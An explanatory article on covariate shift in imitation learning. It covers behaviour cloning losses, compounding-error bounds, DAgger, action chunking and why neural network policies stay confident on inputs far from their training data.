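# Covariate shift in imitation learning: why learned policies act confidently in situations they were never shown

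## What an imitation policy learns, and what its confidence means

Imitation learning is a family of methods for teaching a machine a task by example. A person does the task, sensors record what the person saw and did, and a learning algorithm fits a program that makes the same choices. Engineers use it when showing a task is easier or safer than programming it or letting a robot learn it by trial and error (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*). The recordings cover only the situations the person encountered, but the program will eventually encounter others. Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift.

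Suppose a car has learned to steer from recordings of one careful driver who always kept to the middle of the lane, and it is now half a metre left of centre and pointing slightly outwards. No recording shows the road from that position or how to recover, but the car still steers. It may well hold the wheel straight, as the driver nearly always did, and run onto the grass without a passenger noticing any hesitation.

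### What the training loss measures

The program that steers is a *policy*, a function that maps what an agent observes to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. A *demonstration* is one recorded run by the expert, and a *rollout* is one complete run of the policy. *Behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, splits the demonstrations into pairs of observation s and action a and ignores their order. It then trains the policy to predict a from s, much as a classifier is trained on labelled photographs.

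Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out the two usual losses. If the policy gives probabilities π(a | s), the loss over M recorded pairs is the average negative log-likelihood:

loss = −(1/M) · Σⱼ ln π(aⱼ | sⱼ)

A frame adds 0.105 to the sum if the policy gave the driver's action a probability of 0.9, and 2.303 if it gave a probability of 0.1. If the policy outputs a single steering angle μ(s) instead, the loss is the squared error, (aⱼ − μ(sⱼ))², averaged over the frames. The same μ minimises both losses when the distribution over angles is bell-shaped (Gaussian) with mean μ(s) and a fixed spread σ, because the negative log-likelihood is then the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant.

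The training loss is summed only over recorded frames. Suppose training has produced a policy with the lowest possible loss, and the driver was never recorded half a metre off centre. Two other policies could match this one on every recorded frame, yet at that position one could turn hard left with probability 0.99 while the other steers back to the middle. All three would have the same loss. What a real network outputs there depends on how it extrapolates from the frames it was trained on, and the driver's recordings contain nothing that would correct it.

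Testing on held-out demonstrations does not help much, because they come from the same driver in the same lane. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) shows how misleading such tests can be, in experiments with a low-cost robot arm and four imitation-learning methods. The most common failure was an arm that never left its rest pose. With Diffusion Policy, one of the four methods, this happened in 96% of rollouts when the training recordings included the idle seconds before the demonstrator began to move. Those recordings showed the rest pose, but never an arm that stayed in it, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. Two of these models, trained with a running average of the network's weights, started moving in 12 of 20 rollouts, compared with 2 of 20 for their counterparts without it, yet errors on held-out demonstrations differed by at most 1.5%. Cutting the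 idle seconds from the recordings raised the success rate in matched groups of models from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, and the held-out errors did not predict this improvement.

### Where unfamiliar states come from

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use, while the correct action for each input stays the same. An input that is absent from the training data, or very unlikely given that data, is *out-of-distribution* (OOD). For example, a car half a metre left of centre should steer gently right, in training as in use, but the recordings contain no examples of this. A car that moves from France to Britain has a different problem, because the same view of an empty road calls for a different action there.

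Some of the shift comes from changes in the environment, such as fresh snow, low sun, a parked caravan, or a different town. It can occur on the first frame, before the policy has done anything. The rest is *policy-induced*, meaning that the policy's own errors lead it to states the demonstrator did not visit. Santana lists ordinary causes, including a network too small to reproduce the expert, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors, and delay between command and movement. Any of these can put the car a few centimetres off course. The next image is then a little less like the recordings, the next action is a little worse, and these errors can compound over an episode.

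Many authors, including Santana, use "covariate shift" mainly for the shift a policy causes through its own actions, which can confuse readers who come from statistics. An engineer can list likely outside changes in advance and collect data for them, for example by recording in snow. But the states a policy drives itself into depend on the policy, so nobody knows them until training is over, and retraining changes them. A skilled demonstrator makes the problem worse, because a clumsier driver who wandered and corrected would have left more useful recordings of how to recover.

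Researchers noticed this from the start. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van using a camera image and a laser range finder. The network learned from 1,200 synthetic road pictures. The program that drew them varied nearly 200 settings, including the vehicle's position relative to the road centre, so the data included off-centre views from the beginning. The network drove a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train next on live human driving, but warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also needed examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake.

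Pomerleau reported a remedy in 1991 in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, which describes training a network from a human driver in real time. Software shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to match, so each frame produced fifteen training images. The half-metre error of the car above corresponds to the second shift on that side. Training took about five minutes at roughly 4 miles per hour, after which the network could drive at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour.

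This method of making synthetic pictures depends on geometry. On a road, software can calculate both what the camera would have seen from half a metre to the side and how the driver should have steered from there. There is no such formula for a robot hand that has just knocked over a cup. Even on the road, the synthetic pictures only covered shifts of up to 1.75 metres and didn't address snow.

### What comes out of the policy

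The later ALVINN had 30 output units, one for each steering direction from sharp left to sharp right. Training taught it to produce a hill of activation around the correct direction, which Pomerleau likened to a probability density. To steer, the software found the most active unit and took the centre of mass of the hill around it. Because some unit is always the most active and none of the 30 stood for "unknown", even a photograph with no road in it would have produced a steering angle.

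Current policies produce actions in quite different ways, but they share this gap. A *Gaussian policy* outputs a mean and a spread for each continuous action, and the controller either samples from that bell curve or takes the mean. Designers sometimes fix the spread by hand, in which case it carries no information about the road. If the network learns the spread, it matches the size of the errors on recorded frames, but the loss does not constrain its value when the car is half a metre off centre.

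A *token-based policy* divides each coordinate of the action into bins and picks one bin per coordinate, roughly as a language model picks words. It scores every bin, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Scores of 0, 4 and 0 for left, straight and right give "straight" a probability of 96%. Adding 100 to every score leaves that probability unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

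A *diffusion or flow policy* starts from random noise and turns it into an action in several steps, guided by the observation. The flow policy π₀, for instance, takes ten steps (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Physical AI*). Different noise can lead to different actions, which is useful when the expert had more than one good option. Suppose a traffic cone is in the middle of the lane, and the expert driver passed it half the time on the left and half on the right. A policy trained with squared-error loss predicts the average and drives straight into the cone, whereas a diffusion policy can steer to one side.

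A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large policy, built on a model pretrained on images and text, that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. VLAs differ in how they produce those actions. OpenVLA produces seven tokens per action, six for the gripper's movement and one for opening or closing it, while π₀ uses a different method.

Many of these policies predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions, and execute some or all of it before they use a new observation. Suppose a policy driving a car at 10 metres per second predicts sixteen commands, spaced a tenth of a second apart, and executes the first eight. The car travels eight metres before the policy uses a new image.

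Although any policy with a probabilistic output could in principle spread its probability evenly over all actions in an unfamiliar state, behaviour cloning does not train it to, because states absent from the demonstrations add no term to the loss. Even if the distribution were nearly flat, a controller that always takes the most probable action would act just as promptly. Gammelli and colleagues therefore treat a confidence estimate as a separate mechanism that engineers add to the policy. When confidence falls below a threshold, an expert supplies the action.

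### Three meanings of "confident"

*Action confidence* is the probability a policy assigns to the action it selects, or how closely its sampled actions agree. *CalVLA* (2026) calls a summary of OpenVLA's token probabilities "native confidence" because the same policy produces both the number and the action. Diffusion and flow policies don't give such a probability directly, so measuring their confidence requires sampling several actions and comparing them.

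In everyday speech, a confident driver is one who does not slow down, wobble or stop. Confidence in this sense describes behaviour, so an onlooker can judge it without seeing any number inside the policy.

Confidence can also be an estimate of task success, which *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the probability that the current rollout will eventually succeed, given the instruction and everything observed so far. Such an estimate can be tested for *calibration*. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) adopts a definition under which a calibrated robot succeeds in 80% of the trials for which it reports 80% confidence.

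The car can have any of these without the others. With a squared-error policy, the car drifts smoothly towards the verge, but the policy outputs no action probability. With a token policy that puts 0.97 on hard left in one frame and 0.97 on hard right in the next, action confidence stays high while the car swerves from side to side. In front of the cone, a good policy may give each side 0.5, although the car is almost certain to get past. Once the car is in the ditch, the policy may still put 0.97 on "straight ahead", although the car has no chance of finishing the trip.

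In simulated robot tasks, Zollo and Zemel averaged OpenVLA's probabilities for its selected tokens and compared successful with failed trials. The gap between the two groups tended to be widest about halfway through the task and to close towards the end. Their explanation is that the policy can still assign high probability to its next movement after an irreversible failure. The policy is trained to predict the next action, not whether the task will succeed.

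They give a reason to expect some connection. In familiar states, a policy tends to assign high probabilities and to succeed, while a low probability can be a sign of ambiguity or shift. That is plausible, but it is a better reason to treat a low probability as a warning than to treat a high one as a sign that the policy will succeed. Huang and colleagues likewise argue that failures often show in whether the situation resembles past successes, as well as in how sharply peaked the predicted action distribution is.

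### Missing data and divided drivers

A policy's probabilities also combine two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is variation in the demonstrator's own choices, which more data would not remove. If the driver passed the cone on the left in 500 of 1,000 recordings and on the right in the rest, the best possible prediction is 0.5 for each side, with an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Another 10,000 recordings with the same even split would not change either figure.

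*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from missing data, and more data would remove it. The recordings contain no frames from half a metre left of centre, so they are consistent with any rate of steering right there. Suppose they had four such frames, and the driver steered right in all of them. A driver who steers right only 47% of the time would still steer right four times in a row about once in twenty, so four frames rule out very little. With 400 independent frames, all to the right, the same reasoning rules out rates below about 99%.

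The policy's output does not reflect this difference. When every example steers right, the negative log-likelihood is lowest when the probability of steering right is 1, whether there are four examples or 400. In a real network, shared weights and limited training time weaken this effect, but neither makes the output show how many examples support it. Santana writes that poor coverage leaves the policy "uncertain about the appropriate action". This is true in the epistemic sense when the car is half a metre off centre, but the policy's action confidence can still be 0.97.

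## How small errors carry a policy away from its demonstrations

Suppose a cloned driver picks the wrong steering command on one in a thousand frames from the demonstrator's own drives. If mistakes had no effect on later frames, a 1,000-frame drive would contain one mistake on average. But a mistake changes the frames that follow, and the one-in-a-thousand rate does not apply to those. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the drive's length. Theorists have since found conditions that remove this quadratic growth and others that make the damage far worse.

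### The quadratic bound

Let T be the horizon, the number of decision steps in an episode. Let ε be the probability that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the steps of the demonstrator's runs. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of a run. The theorem, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) restate it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, is

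J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

The derivation is short if the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. If the policy and the demonstrator start in the same state and face the same random events, such as weather and traffic, their runs are identical until they first disagree. The probabilities of disagreement at the individual steps add up to Tε, so the runs diverge with probability at most Tε. After that, the policy can lose at most 1 on each of T steps, so the expected loss from diverging is at most T²ε.

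Some problems reach this limit. A policy that makes all its errors on the first step goes wrong there with probability Tε, and if it can never recover, it incurs loss on all T steps.

More often the risk is spread along the run. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at every step while it is still on the demonstrator's path, and one mistake is never recovered from. By step t it has gone wrong with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. Adding this up over the run gives the expected number of bad steps:

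T − (1 − ε) · (1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ) / ε

The lecture notes *Imitation Learning* (Vodrahalli, 2017) describe a milder case. In each round, a player sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 and presses a button labeled 0 or 1. In the first round, the right button is the one that matches the picture. After that, it matches the picture if the last right answer was 0, and is the other button if the last right answer was 1. A learner that applies this rule using its own last press instead of the last right answer will, after one mistake, be wrong in every round until a second mistake corrects it. The demonstrator never pressed a wrong button, so the recordings contain no examples of recovery. The third column below comes from a formula in Kääriäinen (2006), quoted by Ross and colleagues, for the expected number of mistakes in this kind of problem.

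| Expected bad steps at ε = 0.001 | Errors stay independent | A second mistake cancels the first | No recovery | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 10 |
| T = 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 368 | 1,000 |

Without recovery, a run ten times as long has about 75 times as many bad steps. The factor would be close to 100 if few of the longer runs went wrong, but 63% of them have done so by step 1,000, and a run can only go wrong once.

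The T in these formulas can be shorter than the full task. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests reading it as an effective horizon, which depends on how long the effects of a single mistake can last. An hour of driving at ten decisions a second has 36,000 steps, but if the effects of a bad steering command die out within five seconds, the relevant T is closer to 50.

Bagnell also rules out two more familiar explanations for the failures, a weak model and overfitting, using a simple controller that learned to steer in a racing game. The model was strong enough, because the same kind of linear predictor could do the task when trained differently. Its error on held-out frames was close to its training error, so it was not overfitting. The controller still drove off the road, and more recordings of good driving did not help.

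### DAgger

One remedy for the missing data is to record the right action in the states the policy reaches. Ross and Bagnell's first version trained a separate policy for each time step. The first policy takes step 1, the demonstrator then takes over, and the demonstrator's action at step 2 becomes the training data for the second policy, and so on. Each policy therefore trains on the distribution of states it will meet in use. The method becomes impractical when a task has thousands of steps.

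Ross and colleagues replaced it with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which trains a single policy over several rounds:

1. The demonstrator does the task, and behaviour cloning produces a first policy from the recordings.
2. That policy does the task. At every state it reaches, the demonstrator gives the action they would have taken. The software stores this label but does not execute it.
3. The new pairs of state and label join all the earlier data, and training produces a new policy from the whole collection.
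4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In an optional variant, the demonstrator chooses some of the actions in the early rounds, so that a very poor first policy does not fill the data with states that no later policy will visit.

How much this helps depends on *recoverability*. The recoverability constant u is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can add, in any state the learner reaches, if the demonstrator takes over for the rest of the episode. A driver who takes over a car half a metre off centre can steer back within a second or two, so u is small. If the car has gone over a cliff, the driver can do nothing, and u can be as large as T.

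Ross and colleagues show that a policy with error ε on the states *it* visits costs at most uTε more than the demonstrator, where u is the most that one differing action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator acts from then on. The proof compares runs in which the policy controls the first t steps and the demonstrator controls the rest, for t from 0 to T. Increasing t by one changes only who chooses the action at one step, which adds at most u to the cost, and only when the two choices differ. Adding up the T changes gives uTε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the extra cost is at most 5 if u = 5, but if u = 1,000 the bound is 1,000, which is no better than the quadratic bound.

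The method also needs a single policy that can do well on all the states collected, including those reached by poor early policies. As Bagnell describes the guarantee, either the combined learning problem becomes too hard to solve with low error, or one of the policies trained along the way will perform well.

Ross and colleagues tested imitation learning in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A linear controller read an image of 25 by 19 pixels and set the steering five times a second. Each round added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 frames. According to Bagnell, plain cloning averaged three to four falls per lap. It did not improve with more data, because the demonstrator's laps were all similar. After 15 rounds, the DAgger policy never fell off.

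In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned Mario often got stuck right against an obstacle because no demonstration included that position. DAgger added those positions to the training data, labelled with the correct button presses, and its best policy travelled about 3,030 units per stage, out of roughly 4,200 to 4,300.

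DAgger needs an expert to label the states the learner reaches, so recordings made beforehand aren't enough. The Mario planner could label any state because it had full access to the game's internals. A human driving teacher has to turn a wheel that doesn't steer the car while an unfinished policy drives. In some later methods, the learner queries the expert only in certain states, which reduces the number of labels but requires a reliable way to detect when help is needed.

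### When the quadratic penalty disappears

Most robot learning still uses plain cloning, partly because such a teacher is expensive or unavailable. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that, under certain assumptions, the quadratic penalty comes from earlier analyses of cloning rather than from cloning itself.

One way to measure imitation error is to count the runs in which the policy and demonstrator ever disagree, instead of the steps on which they disagree. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, the proportion of such runs is the same whichever of them is in control, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. Recordings of the demonstrator are therefore enough to estimate how often the policy will leave the demonstrated path, even though they don't show what happens after it leaves.

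Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, including the demonstrator's own, and training selects one that matches all 1,000 recorded runs. A candidate that deviates somewhere in more than 1% of runs has a probability below 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of matching every recorded run. The chance that at least one such candidate does so is below 4.4%, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

The general result, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is

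shortfall ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here the shortfall is the demonstrator's expected reward minus the policy's, R is the range of the total reward, |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and n is the number of recorded runs. If a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, R is 1 and the horizon, T, does not appear in the formula. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, a result previously known only for methods like DAgger.

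The older analysis went wrong by combining two worst cases that can each occur, but not in the same policy. For a given number of recordings, the average error per step is highest when mistakes bunch together in a few runs. For a given error per step, the chance of leaving the demonstrator's path is highest when every mistake falls in a different run.

The result needs several assumptions, including that training minimises the log loss, the average negative log-likelihood from the previous section. Cloning that instead minimises the number of wrong actions has a similar guarantee if it fits the data perfectly but, unlike cloning with log loss, loses it if optimisation leaves a small error.

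The policy class must also be *realizable*, meaning that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the demonstrator exactly. This assumption is the most open to doubt. Bagnell calls it "generally far too strict", and it is hard to believe that a linear controller that sees a racing game in 475 pixels could exactly reproduce a human player. Foster and colleagues confirm that if the best available policy still errs at some fixed rate per step, the extra factor of T can return, at least when the cloning loss counts wrong actions. For log loss, they can avoid the extra factor only by using a stricter measure of how far the best policy is from the demonstrator.

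A third assumption is *parameter sharing*, meaning that the policy uses the same weights at every step, as nearly all current systems do. With separate weights for each step, ln|Π| grows with T, and the quadratic penalty returns. If the demonstrator's choices vary, like those of the driver who passes the traffic cone on either side, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² in the worst case, even when the other assumptions hold.

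Under the same assumptions, Foster and colleagues prove that no method, DAgger included, can improve on cloning's dependence on the horizon for every policy class, even when mistakes are easy to recover from. They also find special cases where interaction helps for other reasons. In one two-step example, the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated rule, but a wrong first action is easy to correct. DAgger can learn the correction from a few episodes, while cloning has to learn the complicated rule.

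Their experiments varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps. In Walker2d, a simulation in which a stick figure learns to walk by moving its joints, the shortfall changed little with the horizon. In the Atari game Beamrider, it fell slightly with longer runs, perhaps because a longer recording contains more examples. In both cases, the imitator started with new random weights but had the same network architecture as the expert, so a perfect copy was possible. The experimenters also scaled the rewards to keep R constant.

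Performance on two other tasks fell as runs got longer. The drop was slight in a simple obstacle-avoidance game and larger when a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complicated expert, which is harder to learn from the same number of examples. The size of the expert networks' weights, a rough measure of complexity, also grew with the horizon, which fits this explanation.

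### Errors that grow with distance

Counting runs with no disagreement works for buttons and words, where a policy can choose exactly what the demonstrator chose. With steering angles, the policy and the driver will disagree on practically every frame of every run, because even 3.21 degrees counts as a disagreement if the driver turned the wheel by 3.20.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) makes this point precise. A learner that sees n noiseless samples of a reasonably smooth function can predict it to within about 1/n, but its chance of being exactly right does not improve. The quantity that must be small in Foster and colleagues' analysis therefore stays at its maximum. The outcome then depends on whether small distances between the policy and the demonstrator shrink or grow.

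Suppose a robot hand is 1 mm off and the error grows by 10% at each step. After 50 steps, the error is 1.1⁵⁰ mm, or about 117 mm. To keep the final error the same over 100 steps, the initial error would have to be about 117 times smaller. If accuracy improves in proportion to the number of demonstrations, that would take about 117 times as many demonstrations.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that such growth can happen even in systems that are stable in a strong sense, not only in those that are hard to control, like a pole balancing on a fingertip. In these stable systems, if two runs start in slightly different states and receive the same commands, the difference between them shrinks exponentially. If it shrinks by 10% a step, a new 1 mm disturbance at every step adds up to at most 10 mm. These systems are also stable in this sense when the demonstrator controls them.

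The theorem concerns *simple* policies. A simple policy depends only on the current state, its average action changes smoothly with the state, and any randomness it adds is the same everywhere. Behaviour cloning with squared error usually produces a simple policy, as does fitting a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread. For some stable systems, every simple policy has an error in use of at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times the best achievable error on the demonstrator's states, where T is the number of steps. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 11 at 50 steps and 131 at 100, though the bound stops growing at a ceiling set by how smooth the policy is. The bound holds for any algorithm that learns only from recordings.

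### Two systems that look the same

The proof uses two possible environments that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations alone. At the core of each is a system with two coordinates, which we can think of as forwards and sideways. The demonstrator moves only forwards in these systems, and both respond identically to forward movement. They respond differently to a sideways error, which the demonstrator never makes.

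Near the demonstrated path a smooth policy is almost linear, so a single number, a, describes how it reacts to a small sideways error. With the values in the proof, each step multiplies the error by 1.25 + a in the first system and by −0.9375 + a in the second. The error shrinks only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1. This requires a to be below −0.25 in the first system and above −0.0625 in the second, so no value works for both. The best compromise, about −0.156, makes the error grow by roughly 9% a step in either system.

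Sending no commands would be safe in both systems. Without commands, a sideways error in the first system would spread into the forward coordinate, which would push back and damp the error. But the demonstrator's forward commands cancel this push, and a policy that copies them accurately cancels it too. This is safe for the demonstrator, who also knows the right sideways correction for the system at hand. The learner could avoid the problem by copying the forward movement badly, but then it would fail at imitation in a different way.

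Half of the demonstrations begin in a separate region of the state space, where the right action follows a complicated curve that a limited number of examples cannot determine exactly. A policy starting there therefore makes a small sideways error on its first step. The proof depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to commands, because a learner that knew this could choose a suitable correction.

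A policy that is not simple can avoid this error growth. Simchowitz and colleagues describe a one-dimensional example in which each step multiplies the error by either +ρ or −ρ, with ρ greater than 1, and then adds the policy's command. The learner knows ρ but not the sign. If the policy alternates between commands of −ρ and +ρ times the current error, one of the two cancels the error exactly, whichever sign is correct. Choosing between them at random also usually works. The spread of the random commands then depends on the state, which a diffusion policy can represent but a Gaussian policy with fixed spread cannot.

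In simulation, Simchowitz and colleagues trained several kinds of policy on 8,192 demonstrations from a four-dimensional version of the hard system, then ran them for up to 32 steps. When they trained a policy by cloning with squared error, its errors compounded heavily, and its error in use rose during training even as its validation loss fell. A diffusion policy that predicted one action at a time did better. Diffusion policies that executed chunks of four or eight actions did better still, and their errors did not grow exponentially. In the long run, however, random commands beat every learned policy, because the system was stable on its own and random commands did not destabilize it. The system was built to be difficult, so we can't infer from these results how often real robots meet such a case.

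### Chunking and recorded recoveries

Chunking succeeded in that simulation even though a policy that executes eight actions without looking has fewer chances to correct itself. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the system's own stability. In the hard system, the damage comes from the policy reacting wrongly to its own last error. During a chunk, the commands are already fixed, so they cannot respond to the error, and the system's stability reduces it. They prove that long enough chunks prevent exponential compounding if the system is stable without feedback.

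Many robot arms meet this condition. The policy outputs target positions for the hand, and a fast low-level controller moves it there, so two arms that start slightly apart and receive the same targets end up close together. A car does not meet the condition, because if it points one degree to the left and the wheel stays straight, it drifts 17 cm for every 10 metres it travels. A longer chunk lets it drift further.

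Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for systems that are unstable without feedback, no method that learns only from the demonstrator's normal runs can always avoid exponential error. If the system has enough dimensions, giving the policy history, randomness or action chunking doesn't help in the worst case, so the remaining option is to change the data.

Plain cloning is enough if the demonstrator can stabilise the system and the recorded states are *well spread*, forming a smooth cloud around the path instead of a thin line along it. If a smooth policy has a low average error over this cloud, its error must also be low just beside the path, where its own mistakes will take it. The total error in use then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T, plus a term for the edges of the cloud, where recorded states are sparse.

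Zhang and colleagues get such data by adding random noise to the demonstrator's commands as the system executes them. The noise pushes the system off course, and the recordings show how the demonstrator brings it back. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as methods with repeated rounds of expert labelling. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger, which did worse because its early learned policies produced poor runs. The noise serves the same purpose as Pomerleau's shifted camera images, but here the demonstrator supplies the corrections.

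### What decides the growth

The results rest on different assumptions. Ross and Bagnell hold the error rate per step fixed and let the run get longer. Foster and colleagues hold the number of demonstrations fixed and assume that the network can copy the demonstrator perfectly. Under that assumption, a policy that often leaves the path would match the recordings worse than the perfect copy, so training would reject it. Training cannot rule out such policies this way if the network is unable to reproduce the demonstrator, which probably explains why DAgger helped so much in the racing game and more laps of good driving did not.

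Simchowitz and colleagues show that errors grow exponentially in some continuous systems, but not that they do in most. In Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, the horizon made little difference. How much errors grow on a particular robot depends on whether the policy can represent what the demonstrator does, whether the machine damps errors by itself, and whether the data include recoveries. The cloned car from the previous section does badly on the last two, because it does not return to its lane unaided and its driver never left the middle, so the data contain no recoveries.

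All of this explains how a policy arrives in unfamiliar states, but not why it is confident there. The quadratic bound assumes the worst about every step after the first mistake, and it is the same whether the policy gives its wrong action a probability of 0.4 or 0.99. The argument by Foster and colleagues does not depend on what the policy does once it has left the path. In the proof by Simchowitz and colleagues, the policy can be a plain function from states to commands, with no probabilities. Whether a policy's action confidence falls as it drifts depends on what its neural network computes for inputs far from the training data.

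## Why a neural network can be confident far from its training data

Two results, which apply to different networks and inputs, describe what a network computes far from its training data. A theorem from 2018 shows that a common kind of network becomes almost certain of one answer if its input moves far enough away. Experiments from 2023 found that outputs on unfamiliar inputs usually drift towards a fixed default. Either effect can leave a policy confidently wrong.

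### Straight lines that never end

Many networks use *ReLU* units (rectified linear units). Each unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay on, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output scores change along straight lines as the input changes. When a unit switches on or off, the slopes change. The graph of each output score is therefore made up of a finite number of flat pieces joined at their edges.

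*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) considers a ray going outwards from the origin, where every input value is zero. Each flat piece covers a convex region, so a ray that leaves a region cannot return to it. Because the number of regions is finite, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. There, the score of every action changes at a constant rate. The gap between the fastest-rising score and the others therefore grows linearly with distance, and softmax turns it into a probability that tends to 1. This happens along almost every ray, provided that no two actions have exactly the same slopes within a region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network breaking that condition unless its output is constant.

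Suppose a policy chooses between left and right, its training data extend only to x = 1, and the score for left exceeds the score for right by 2x. The probability of left is then 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ), which rises from 0.88 at x = 1 to 0.99995 at x = 5, so the policy is far more confident well outside its training data than at the edge of them.

*Temperature scaling*, a common fix for overconfident classifiers, divides every score by a number T. With T = 10, the probability of left drops to 0.55 at x = 1 and 0.73 at x = 5, but it still reaches 0.99995 at x = 50. The overconfidence remains, but it starts farther from the training data. The network is also more confident at x = 5 than at x = 1 whatever the value of T, so a rule that refuses to act below some confidence threshold would reject the familiar input (x = 1) before the unfamiliar one (x = 5).

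In a *radial-basis network*, by contrast, each hidden unit compares the input with a stored example. Its response is exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between the two and γ sets how quickly the response fades. Far from every example, all the responses are close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal and softmax gives each of K actions a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues calculate how far away the input must be for this to happen. With two actions, γ = 1 and output weights that differ by at most 10 in total, both probabilities are within 0.01 of 0.5 once the nearest example is 2.5 units away. This network also uses softmax and the same training loss as the ReLU network, so neither can be the whole cause of the overconfidence. The difference is in the hidden units, whose responses can keep growing in a ReLU network as the input moves farther away.

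### Bounded images and normalised networks

A camera image cannot move arbitrarily far from the training data, because no pixel is darker than black or brighter than white. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem therefore does not apply directly to images. To test how much protection this limit gives, they multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Many of the resulting pixels were brighter than white, but when the researchers clipped them to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still got more than 95% confidence on each of four datasets.

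Many current networks use smoother units than ReLU, such as GELU, which is common in transformers. A GELU unit flattens out on one side and grows in a straight line on the other. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) examined 15 small GELU networks trained to reproduce x² between −3 and 3. The outputs of 14 grew without limit in both directions, because some of their units grow to the left and others to the right.

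*Layer normalisation* has a larger effect. It rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread, separately for each input, so making the input ten times larger barely affects the layers that follow. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the expected output bounded, however far the input moves. In their tests on one-dimensional curves, ordinary finite networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with one normalisation layer soon levelled off. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation keeps a classifier's scores bounded, so its confidence cannot tend to 1. Batch normalisation, which rescales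 using statistics from the training data, gives no such guarantee.

But a bounded score can still be large. Suppose the last layer has 100 features, which normalisation scales to a vector of length 10, and the weight vectors for left and right differ by a vector of length 1. The gap between the two scores is then at most 10, so confidence can reach 0.99995, the same as at x = 5 in the example above. Normalisation prevents the limiting behaviour that Hein and colleagues describe, but a network can still be highly confident far from its training data.

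Two other remedies change the training. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalised confident answers to them. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10, the value for an even split over ten classes, but confidence on photographs of objects outside those classes stayed at 0.76. Rashid and colleagues instead gave the classifier an extra class for "none of these", whose score depends on the squares of the features. Far from the training data, this score grows faster than the linear scores of the ordinary classes, so the extra class gets the highest score. To work on images closer to the training data, this method also needs examples of unfamiliar inputs. For a driving policy, an engineer would have to collect scenes that call for no ordinary action, and the states that a policy drives itself into look much more like ordinary driving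 than like noise.

### Drift towards a default

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied images and text, where inputs have thousands of dimensions and the unfamiliar ones are usually blurred, redrawn or photographed elsewhere. They measured unfamiliarity by training a separate classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. Across eight datasets, they found that a network's outputs moved towards a constant as its inputs became less familiar. That constant was close to the single output with the lowest average training loss, which is the best prediction the network could make without seeing its input. This happened in both convolutional networks and transformers, and with three different losses.

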